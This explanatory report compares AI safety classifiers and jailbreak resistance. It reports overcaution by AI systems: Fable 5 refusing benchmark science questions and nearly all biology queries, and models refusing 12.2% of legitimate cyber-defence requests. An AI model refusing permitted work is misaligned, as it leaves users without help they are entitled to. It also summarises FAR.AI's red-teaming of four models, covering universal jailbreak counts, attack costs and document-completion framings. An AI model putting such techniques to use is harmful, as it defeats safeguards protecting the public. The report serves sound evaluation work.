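The final system in Anthropic's tests flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million, including those it was right to flag. Most requests have nothing to do with weapons, so the rate could be much higher for subjects that do. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology, and every flag fell on one of those, the system would flag 5% of requests on these subjects.

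When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards affected some test scores much more than others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports results from Vals AI, a company that tests models. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the company's main index from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% without that fallback. The safeguards must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the questions in an ordinary academic test. Fable 5 also refused about 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult set, and about 35% of a set of long computer tasks. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

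Those figures are now out of date. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) says Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked so that people could use it for other work in the meantime. In August, after rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier, Anthropic found in its own tests that about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. If the invented classifier had 85% fewer false alarms and still caught 95 harmful requests, about 11% of its flags would be correct. Anthropic checked that its new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use requests, but didn't publish the share it catches.

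People who defend computer systems have had similar trouble with refusals. In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) analysed 2,390 interactions from a competition in which students protect live systems from professional attackers. Every request had a legitimate defensive purpose, but 12.2% ended in an outright refusal. The rate was 43.8% for system hardening (making a system more secure) and zero for log analysis. Refusal was 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and a defender's half-finished checklist would probably contain several of these. The words may not be the whole cause, because requests that contain them could also involve more sensitive work.

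None of these tests measured how often a safeguard blocks harmless lists. Maskey and colleagues found that mistaken refusals vary by task, so false-alarm rates for exam questions or competition requests are only a rough guide to the rate for lists.

### How four leading models compare

FAR.AI's tests in the summer of 2026 are the best public comparison of how well the leading models' safeguards resist attack. Of the 1,500 jailbreaks that the nonprofit tried on each model, 1,000 were random combinations of known techniques and 500 were an expert's designs. The universal ones, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain, break down as follows:

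| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The last two costs are statistical lower limits. If a universal jailbreak exists for these models, Timm and colleagues are 95% confident that an attacker using their tools and random search would have to spend at least that much to find it. Their automated graders missed about 24% of the successes that human graders identified, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low, but the differences between models are far too large for grading errors to explain.

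Some of the jailbreaks in the tests present the request as a document or a piece of code to complete, but the tests don't score these separately. The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cover these formats too. For Grok and Gemini, the published totals don't show whether completion formats worked better or worse than others. Completing a document is also not quite the same as supplying the missing members of a set.

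Models can score the same zero because of different safeguards. When Timm and colleagues sent the harmful requests without any jailbreak, Anthropic's system blocked every one before Fable 5 produced any output. OpenAI's system blocked at least 80% of requests about biology and cybersecurity in the same way, but at most 20% of those in the other domains, where refusal was mostly left to GPT-5.6 Sol itself. The result for Fable 5 is good evidence about Anthropic's classifiers, but weak evidence about how the model would respond to a partial list that they failed to flag.

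A test that finds no jailbreak doesn't rule out one that other testers could find. The UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert testing, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI says it fixed the problem before release, though the institute couldn't verify the final version. FAR.AI later found no universal jailbreak for the same model, but *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the results as "a floor, not a clean bill of health". The fix may have worked, or FAR.AI's tests may not have included the right attack.

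FAR.AI didn't test harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. During the tests in July, Fable 5 still had the launch version of its biology classifier, which blocked almost every question on the subject. To compare defences against pattern-completion jailbreaks fairly, testers would have to measure both how many restricted items each model supplies and how many harmless lists it refuses to complete.
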